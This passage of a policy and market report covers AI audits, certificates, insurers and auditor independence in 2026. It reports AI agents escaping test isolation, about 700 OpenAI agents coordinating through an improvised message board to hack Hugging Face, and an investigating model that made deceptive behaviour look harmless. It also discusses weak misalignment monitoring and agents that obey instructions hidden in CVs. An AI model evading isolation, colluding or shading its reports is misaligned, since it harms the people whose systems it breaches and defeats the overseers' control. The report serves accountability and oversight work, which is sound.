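However, the Center can replace only some private work. If a full evaluation cost $500,000, also an invented figure, the Center's entire budget would pay for 20 a year and leave nothing for writing guidelines. Its tests also cover few of the risks that worry ordinary customers, and a developer cannot easily reassure a bank with a result that the government does not share.

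Government testing can even increase private testing, because it gives developers a reason to test their models themselves first. In June 2026 the administration effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. If a developer would lose $10 million for each day its model was unavailable, a $2 million test that shortened the delay by one day would save five times what it cost.

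Free testing probably displaces some private testing for weapons and cyberattack risks, where the government knows more than private firms do, but also encourages developers to look for the same problems beforehand. No public data show which effect is larger. Either way, only a handful of companies build models advanced enough to interest the Center.

### Thirty days of early access

Trump signed an executive order formalising early government access on 2 June 2026. A draft had asked developers for 90 days of access before publication, but the administration dropped the 90-day period after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order reduced it to 30 days.

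The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
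3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports generally describe them as coming before public release. If a developer then gave a group of banks and utilities a month to fix their systems, the government could have the model 60 days before the public.

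Developers may refuse to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so it creates no statutory demand for testing. But after what happened to Anthropic's models, a company may not feel entirely free to refuse, since the government can still use export controls.

The order gives more direct help to sellers of security tools. It instructs agencies to improve federal network defences and to look for grant money for applicants developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities. In a market forecast, this spending belongs under cybersecurity, because none of it pays for independent assessments of AI developers.

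### The framework stays secret

On 4 August the administration reviewed its draft framework for early access with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

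The administration had not publicly explained the secrecy at that point, and Forlini could not establish whether national security was the reason. Security is a reasonable argument for hiding part of the framework. An attacker could learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. This argument does not apply to the timetable, the protection of developers' trade secrets or how the government picks trusted partners.

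In a letter to Trump on 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations similarly accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework while working on legislation.

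Keeping the threshold secret also limits the market for private testing. China publishes the pass marks for its chatbot tests, so any competent firm can help a developer prepare. American testing firms can search for dangerous abilities in general, but they cannot measure a model against the threshold because they are not allowed to know it. Only the government can tell a developer whether its model is covered.

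### Four layers of control

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the tests they were taking. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. xAI appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but did not sign.

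Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that the companies agreed to establish:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff who train and run the models | Monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, and stop them from getting into other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
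| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company fixes the problems |

If a model finds a way onto the internet during a test, an alarm in the first layer should alert the engineers. The internal team would check that the alarm went off and that the engineers closed the gap. The outside auditor would examine both groups' work, and the board committee would ask why the gap existed and whether others remained.

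Like the Illinois audit, the third layer concerns a company's controls. But Illinois auditors will measure a company against a published framework, and the state can seek a penalty if the company refuses an audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirement. Its text acknowledges that legislators might eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

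### Deadlines for hiring but not for auditing

The accord originally contained no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. It began work that month by telling developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

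| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum standards that those controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

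Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still describes the accord as "nonbinding". There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check. Auditors hired early could help improve those standards, but they would then be assessing controls they had helped design.

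The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. It does not require companies to publish the results, and it sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. A developer could arguably meet the commitment by hiring the consultancy that wrote its security procedures to review only one of them, then showing the report only to its board.

The administration also has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to ABC News. The FTC could provide some enforcement, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer advertised an independent audit that never took place, the commission might have a case. Its case would be much weaker if the audit took place but was superficial.

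Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes the fullest criticism of these gaps. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and an independent check on the quality of their work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor did not examine, so that customers do not mistake a narrow review for an endorsement of the whole system.

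Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured firms like itself, but Desai's description of the gaps is accurate. Her remedies are harder to judge, because strict accreditation could exclude small groups of researchers who know the models better than most auditors. She accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The companies also had only four weeks between the December agreement and the hiring deadline, far too little time to create an accreditation scheme. The six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could use those meetings to define an acceptable auditor.

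The direct revenue from the accord will probably be modest. If all six companies bought one audit a year at an invented price of $4 million, auditors would earn $24 million. No statute requires that spending, though some of it may be early preparation for the Illinois audits.

### A federal audit that judges safety

A proposal in Congress would go much further. Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), independent verification organisations (IVOs) would audit frontier developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

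The draft uses California's term, IVO, but makes the audits compulsory. An IVO would need a licence, and the Center would analyse its reports. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. At the same invented price of $4 million per audit, these would bring in $32 million a year, compared with $16 million for yearly audits.

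Under the draft, an IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework, governance and monitoring were adequate. If a developer promised to add safeguards once its model could answer half of a set of questions about biological weapons, an IVO, unlike an Illinois auditor, would have to decide whether half was a sensible limit.

Under the draft's test, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to an attack costing $500 billion. If the chance of the attack is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $500 million and the model passes easily. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. The result changes at 4 per cent, and no auditor can currently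 estimate such a probability nearly that precisely. The developer also has an obvious reason to overstate the benefits.

This test would make it harder for a company to pass by making easy promises and keeping them, but it requires a judgement that auditors have no agreed method for making. An IVO that refused to approve a model could expect its client to challenge every number, while one that approved every model would be hard to prove wrong until a disaster occurred.

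In exchange for federal rules, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably block the Illinois audit, which applies to developers because of the models they train. New York City's hiring law is more likely to survive because it regulates employers that use a tool. If the ban took effect before the first IVOs were licensed, developers could go for a time without any compulsory audit.

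House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, even though Trahan is a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, House members introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Both are still proposals, so auditors cannot yet count on revenue from either.

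### What federal buyers ask for

Federal agencies can demand evidence of testing without a new law, because they decide what to buy. Since April 2025, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, have required them to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. Screening job applicants normally counts as high-impact.

If Tamar wanted to sell its hiring software to a federal agency, the agency would need to know how the software performs on realistic applications. It could ask Tamar for test results or run sample applications through the software and check the rankings. Someone at the agency who had not worked on the project would have to review the assessment. These checks would give Tamar a reason to test its product thoroughly, but neither side would have to hire an outside auditor.

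Another memorandum, from December 2025, implements Trump's order that large language models, the AI behind chatbots, be truthful and ideologically neutral if the government buys them. Agencies must obtain documents from the seller, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's design and limits. Sellers can write these documents themselves.

An older purchasing rule creates more work for independent assessors. FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, has long relied on accredited outside firms to check a provider's security before agencies use its service. If Tamar ran its software in the cloud for a federal agency, it might have to pay one of these firms. The assessor would examine matters such as encryption and access to applicants' data, but could approve the service without checking which applicants the model rejects.

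## Private certificates, insurers and the independence of auditors, 2023–2026

No law requires Tamar to buy a certificate for its hiring software, but the supermarket's purchasing department may ask for one anyway. Without a certificate, the supermarket has to write its own questions about AI risk and decide whether to believe the answers. The assessment firm Schellman argues that such one-off risk assessments slow purchasing. If so, the main benefit of a certificate to Tamar is a quicker sale.

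### Buying an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Tamar would first choose the scope of its certificate, which might cover the team that builds the ranking model but not the team that builds its payroll software. The certifier then audits the management system in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads Tamar's policies and risk assessments and decides whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the policies. If Tamar's rules require a manager to approve every model update, the auditor might pick five recent updates and ask to see the approvals.

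Tamar must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The auditor rechecks only parts of the system at the two annual visits that follow, but renewal requires a fuller audit.

The fee depends mainly on how many days the auditing takes. The EU's 2021 cost estimates put an audit of a quality management system, which is similar work, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day. If the initial audit took nine days and each of two later visits took three (both invented figures), Tamar would pay €15,000 to €30,000 over three years, or €5,000 to €10,000 a year. Its own staff would probably spend far more than 15 days preparing.

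ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers themselves, such as auditors' knowledge of AI. Schellman was the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that the firm sought accreditation because its clients were planning large investments in AI and would need to show that they used it responsibly. Schellman's decision therefore rested on its clients' plans at least as much as on legislation.

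Competitors have followed, including the accounting firm Aprio, which gained its accreditation in July 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026). Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services, much as they earlier expanded into checking companies' environmental and social claims. These firms already audit many potential buyers of AI reviews, which gives them an advantage over specialists.

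In the EU, the certificate still gives Tamar no presumption of conformity, because the Commission cited EN 18286 instead.

### Certificates for AI agents

Suppose Tamar adds an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, to email applicants and book interviews. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not show how the agent behaves when an applicant tries to trick it.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for such agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, says that a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed the standard. Fieldguide (2026), a software company that Schellman certified, lists four subjects that AIUC-1 covers: data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. For Tamar's agent, an assessor might test whether:

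- it reveals one applicant's details to another
- it offers someone a job, which it has no authority to do
- it obeys instructions hidden in a CV
- it invents a salary.

In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. American companies already widely use SOC 2 reports to reassure customers about security. In the examination, a licensed accountant checks a company's controls over its information systems against AICPA's criteria. AICPA is now proposing to change those criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). The accountant might check who can open the database of applicants, but would not normally try to fool the agent. AIUC-1 adds technical tests, which Desai says assessors repeat every quarter.

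| Product | What the assessor examines | How often |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages its AI | Yearly visits, with a fuller audit every three years |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over information systems | Usually a new report each year |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The safeguards and behaviour of AI agents | Technical tests every quarter |

Quarterly testing suits a product that changes often, although Tamar could release a dozen versions between tests if it updates its agent every week. It also gives testers 12 rounds of work over three years, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does one initial audit and two shorter visits in that time.

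Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC describe their certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. But a review of business risk may miss harm to people other than the system's owner, such as qualified applicants whom an agent turns away at no loss to the owner.

Buyers use the certificate as advertising. Fieldguide called itself the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn AIUC-1. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Companies can still be first in categories this narrow, so few of their direct competitors can have the certificate. Its value as advertising will fall as more of them get it, but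 by then customers may expect it, and companies without it may lose sales.

Some schemes also earn money from assessors. The engineering association IEEE charges new lead assessors $999 a year for a licence to carry out its CertifAIEd assessments of AI products. Assessors charge separately for the audits themselves.

### What an insurer can demand

AIUC is an insurance business that also owns a standard, AIUC-1. An insurer that covers damage done by AI agents wants to know how likely that damage is, and AIUC-1 provides test results it can use. Scottish Financial News reports that other insurers have also begun to offer AI policies.

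An insurer can encourage testing by offering a discount. Suppose Tamar pays €20,000 a year for liability insurance and would get 15 per cent off with a certificate costing €7,500 a year. The discount saves only €3,000, so Tamar would not buy the certificate for that reason alone.

An exclusion gives Tamar a much stronger reason to get certified. If its ordinary policy stops covering claims caused by AI, Tamar needs separate cover, which the insurer may refuse to sell without a certificate. The supermarket may refuse to sign with an uninsured supplier. If the contract would bring Tamar €60,000 in profit, €7,500 is a small price for the certificate. These figures are invented, but the example shows why a forecaster should pay more attention to what insurers refuse to cover than to the discounts they advertise.

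The Decoder describes a similar hope that pressure from insurers and large corporate customers could push the largest AI developers to accept outside audits without a government mandate. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, has founded a non-profit called AVERI to promote such audits and has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

An insurer loses money if it accepts a worthless certificate, while a certifier may lose nothing. However, the insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. An applicant who is rejected by an AI system but never learns why, and never sues, costs it nothing. Insurers also need past claims to judge which tests predict losses, and AI agents are too new to have produced many. AIUC has mixed incentives, because a strict standard should reduce its claims but an easy one would attract more customers.

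### An inquiry that ran on OpenAI's credits

In all these schemes, the company being assessed normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation limits this problem, and accountants have professional rules about financial and personal ties to clients, but auditors still have an incentive to pass the companies that pay them.

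METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no payment from companies for its independent assessments. Two of its 2026 investigations show how much influence a company can still have over an assessment it doesn't pay for.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

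The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of free credits for its models. They needed the credits because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens (fragments of words) long, far too much for three people to read. The investigators did not profit from the credits, but the credits led them to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident.

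The model once missed a large amount of data and once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so its summaries could make deceptive behaviour look harmless. Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but could not rule it out. Investigators with their own money could have checked its work with another company's model, provided OpenAI gave that model access to the transcripts.

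OpenAI also helped set the questions. The two sides agreed on seven, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. These topics might have mattered most to a customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its data.

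The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided most of the rest, and they revised their report substantially. If OpenAI had been less cooperative, they would have had to publish conclusions based on about a fifth of the transcripts. They also could not question the main model involved, though OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it.

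OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report mentions it.

They worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they acknowledge that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An unpaid auditor can worry about losing access just as much as a paid one worries about losing a client.

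A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law for serious incidents. Such a law would solve the access problem, but someone would still have to pay for the computing. If $400,000 is typical, the computing alone for a serious AI investigation costs far more than a management certificate.

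### What Anthropic let outsiders see

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The reviews show that METR is willing to criticise a company it depends on for access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

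The terms varied over the autumn.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Test scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| October: review of misalignment risk | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact, but redacted nothing |
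| November: assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary and approved the final text after Anthropic edited it, but the final text does not show which words changed.

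The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

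Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review, since people who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and only a reviewer with private access could have noticed the difference. The review was fairly light, however, because the reviewers saw Anthropic's account of its evidence but could not inspect the underlying systems.

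Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in advanced models, to own no shares in the company they assess, and not to depend on that company financially or operationally.

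But more access led to more redaction. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their work. This is probably the redaction that Liam Byrne raised with the British Prime Minister.

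Anthropic's reason is serious. If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the danger that METR is trying to measure. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts cannot offer a better interpretation without seeing the evidence.

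A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's commitment to act on such a threshold is worth little if nobody outside the company can determine whether it has been crossed.

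### Whether METR is independent enough

The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot do this job, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

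METR's critical findings are evidence against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic, but not against Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The Illinois audit law will make auditors more like bank supervisors from 2028, because it requires developers to give their auditor access.

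When participation is voluntary, a company can also withdraw without the public knowing. METR ran a pilot in early 2026 in which several companies shared information for a joint report. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. The companies could not veto the joint report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. Still, readers would not have known if a company had left because its results looked bad. New York employers who pay for a bias audit and then decline to post it create the same problem.

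Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in the OpenAI case, has a different worry. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Training may also have taught a model to do well on alignment tests without making it safer.

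On this view, even a perfectly independent auditor could fail to give a reliable answer. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue over it and develop better methods. Anthropic's redactions make that harder. Her objection applies less to ordinary certificates, since an assessor can easily check whether Tamar's agent reveals an applicant's address.

### Changing who chooses and pays

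Registers and codes of conduct, such as California's register of auditors and Britain's planned professional code, are meant to improve auditors' behaviour, but they let clients choose their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards. Developers who opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would choose the auditor for each job.

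Under this system an auditor could fail a developer without losing its next contract. New firms could also find work without contacts at the large AI companies. The federation compares the idea to financial audits of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. The clearinghouse would go further, because public companies still pick their own auditors from those the board has approved.

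Someone has to pay for the clearinghouse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers each need a $4 million audit and the clearinghouse costs $6 million a year to run.

fee per developer = audit price + running costs ÷ number of developers

Each developer would pay $4 million plus a sixth of $6 million, or $5 million. If three of them left, the remaining three would pay $6 million each, which would give them a reason to leave too. The developers with the most to hide would probably never join. An assigned auditor might also need weeks to learn systems that the developer's regular auditor already understood.

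The federation partly recognises the risk of government oversight. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. That influence could also reach the clearinghouse, where officials might steer difficult audits towards friendly firms. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* avoids some of this risk by putting an independent non-profit in charge of a shared fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set eligibility rules for assessors, such as experience in red teaming and strong internal security, and keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. The fund would still depend on companies continuing to contribute.

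The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what auditors examine. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Assigning auditors neutrally would not have helped there, because an auditor with no ties to the employer would have calculated the same impact ratios.

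A wider audit costs more. If testing Tamar's model costs €20,000, and an auditor also visits five of its customers at €4,000 each to see how recruiters use the rankings, the total doubles to €40,000. The auditor might learn from those visits that recruiters never look below the top ten names, which testing the model alone would not show. Small companies may be unable to afford this, and Desai warns that if assurance is too expensive for smaller developers, there will be gaps across the market. A legislature could keep costs down by requiring the wider audit only for uses such as hiring and lending, where someone can lose a job or a home because of a mistake.

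## Published estimates of the market's size, 2024–2026

No statistical agency appears to track worldwide spending on certificates, audits and governance software like Tamar's. The only available totals are estimates from research firms, investors and governments, which range from a few hundred million dollars a year to a few hundred billion.

The research firm Gartner published two of the lower estimates. Its February press release, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), puts spending on AI governance at $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that a wider market, which it calls "securing AI", would reach $4.8 billion in 2027.

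Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* gives a much higher figure for software alone. It forecasts that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will reach $15.8 billion by 2030, or 7 per cent of all spending on AI software.

The largest estimate comes from *Risk and Reward*, the 2024 AI Assurance Technology Market Report by the venture capital firm Juniper Ventures. According to *Assuring growth*, a Social Market Foundation briefing (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), the report projects that the world market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The British government's figure of £1.01 billion, based on a count of 524 suppliers, covers only the UK and measures gross value added (GVA).

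| Publisher | Date | What it counts | Region | Starting value | Forecast | Method disclosed | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | February 2026 | AI governance platforms | World | $492 million in 2026 | Over $1 billion by 2030 | None in the release | Sells research and conferences |
| Gartner | August 2026 | Tools for securing AI, including governance platforms | World | $2.8 billion in 2026 | $4.8 billion in 2027, $7.7 billion in 2028 | Segment totals only | Sells research and conferences |
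| Forrester | Undated | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | World | About $3.3 billion in 2024 (implied) | $15.8 billion by 2030 | In a paid report | Sells the report |
| Juniper Ventures | 2024 | AI assurance technology, including some not yet invented | World | $1.6 billion in 2023 | $276 billion by 2030 | Broad definition and a model | Invests in the industry |
| DSIT | November 2024 | Assurance goods and services | UK | £1.01 billion GVA | £6.53 billion GVA by 2035 | Supplier count and growth assumption | Promotes the industry |
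| UK government | September 2025 | The same | UK | £1.01 billion GVA | £18.8 billion GVA by 2035 | No calculation | Promotes the industry |

Every publisher in the table has some reason to favour a large estimate. Gartner's February release advertises the company's buyers' guide to governance platforms. It also cites a Gartner survey of 360 organisations, in which those with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI very effectively. That may be because organisations that already govern AI well are more likely to buy platforms.

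Juniper has the most direct interest. It invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. A forecast of 170-fold growth is useful to a firm raising money for such investments. Juniper has also put its investors' money behind the forecast, so it may well believe the figure, but readers still have reason to want to see the assumptions.

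### Gartner's two figures for governance platforms

Gartner's August release divides the market for securing AI into five segments, with these forecasts:

| Segment | 2026 spending | Growth in 2026 | 2027 spending | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | 82.1% | $851 million | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | $433 million | 86.6% | $749 million | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | 77.4% | $462 million | 68.0% |
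| AI gateway | $251 million | 80.6% | $429 million | 70.9% |
| Other securing AI | $1,368 million | 83.9% | $2,292 million | 67.5% |
| Total | $2,835 million | 83.0% | $4,783 million | 68.7% |

Application security would protect Tamar's ranking model from instructions hidden in a CV. Usage control would stop a recruiter at the supermarket from pasting applicants' details into an unapproved chatbot. A gateway sits between a company's software and the AI models it calls, and can record or block requests.

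"Other securing AI" makes up nearly half of Gartner's total and is more than twice as large as application security, which Gartner calls the largest category. The release does not explain what "other securing AI" contains.

Governance platforms account for less than a tenth of the $4.8 billion market that Gartner estimates for 2027. Calling the full amount "the AI governance market" would therefore overstate Gartner's estimate for these platforms about tenfold.

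In its February release, Gartner expected $492 million of spending on AI governance in 2026. In its August release, it expected $275 million for governance platforms in the same year, 44 per cent less, and did not explain the change.

Gartner may have lowered its estimate or counted different products. The February text refers to "spending on AI governance", which could cover more than platforms, although the headline and the rest of the release are about platforms. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026), an industry analyst's account of a July forecast for Gartner's clients, mentions a third Gartner category, "AI observability and governance" tooling, worth $3.9 billion by 2030.

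The growth rates differ too. For February's figures, the calculation is:

annual growth = (1,000 ÷ 492)^(1/4) − 1 = 19 per cent

This is a minimum, because Gartner expects spending to pass $1 billion. In August it forecast a smaller starting market but faster growth, including 68 per cent in 2027 alone, so the two forecasts could still arrive at a similar figure. If spending on governance platforms reaches $462 million in 2027, it would need to grow by only 29 per cent a year after that to reach $1 billion in 2030.

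February's release also contains a confusing prediction that AI regulation will extend to 75 per cent of the world's economies by 2030, "driving $1 billion in total compliance spend". If that were literally true, governance platforms would use up the whole compliance budget and leave nothing for lawyers, auditors or companies' own staff.

If complying with AI law cost only $1 billion in total, governance platforms would cost more than they saved. Gartner projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20 per cent, which would save $200 million, a fifth of what the software costs. The European Commission's 2021 estimate of compliance costs was €100 million to €500 million for high-risk systems in the EU alone. Gartner probably meant that regulation would help to drive $1 billion of spending on governance platforms, so the figure is not a sound estimate of what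 it costs to comply with AI law.

### Governance platforms as a share of AI spending

In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide AI spending would total $2.59 trillion in 2026. The $492 million figure from February is about 0.02 per cent of that.

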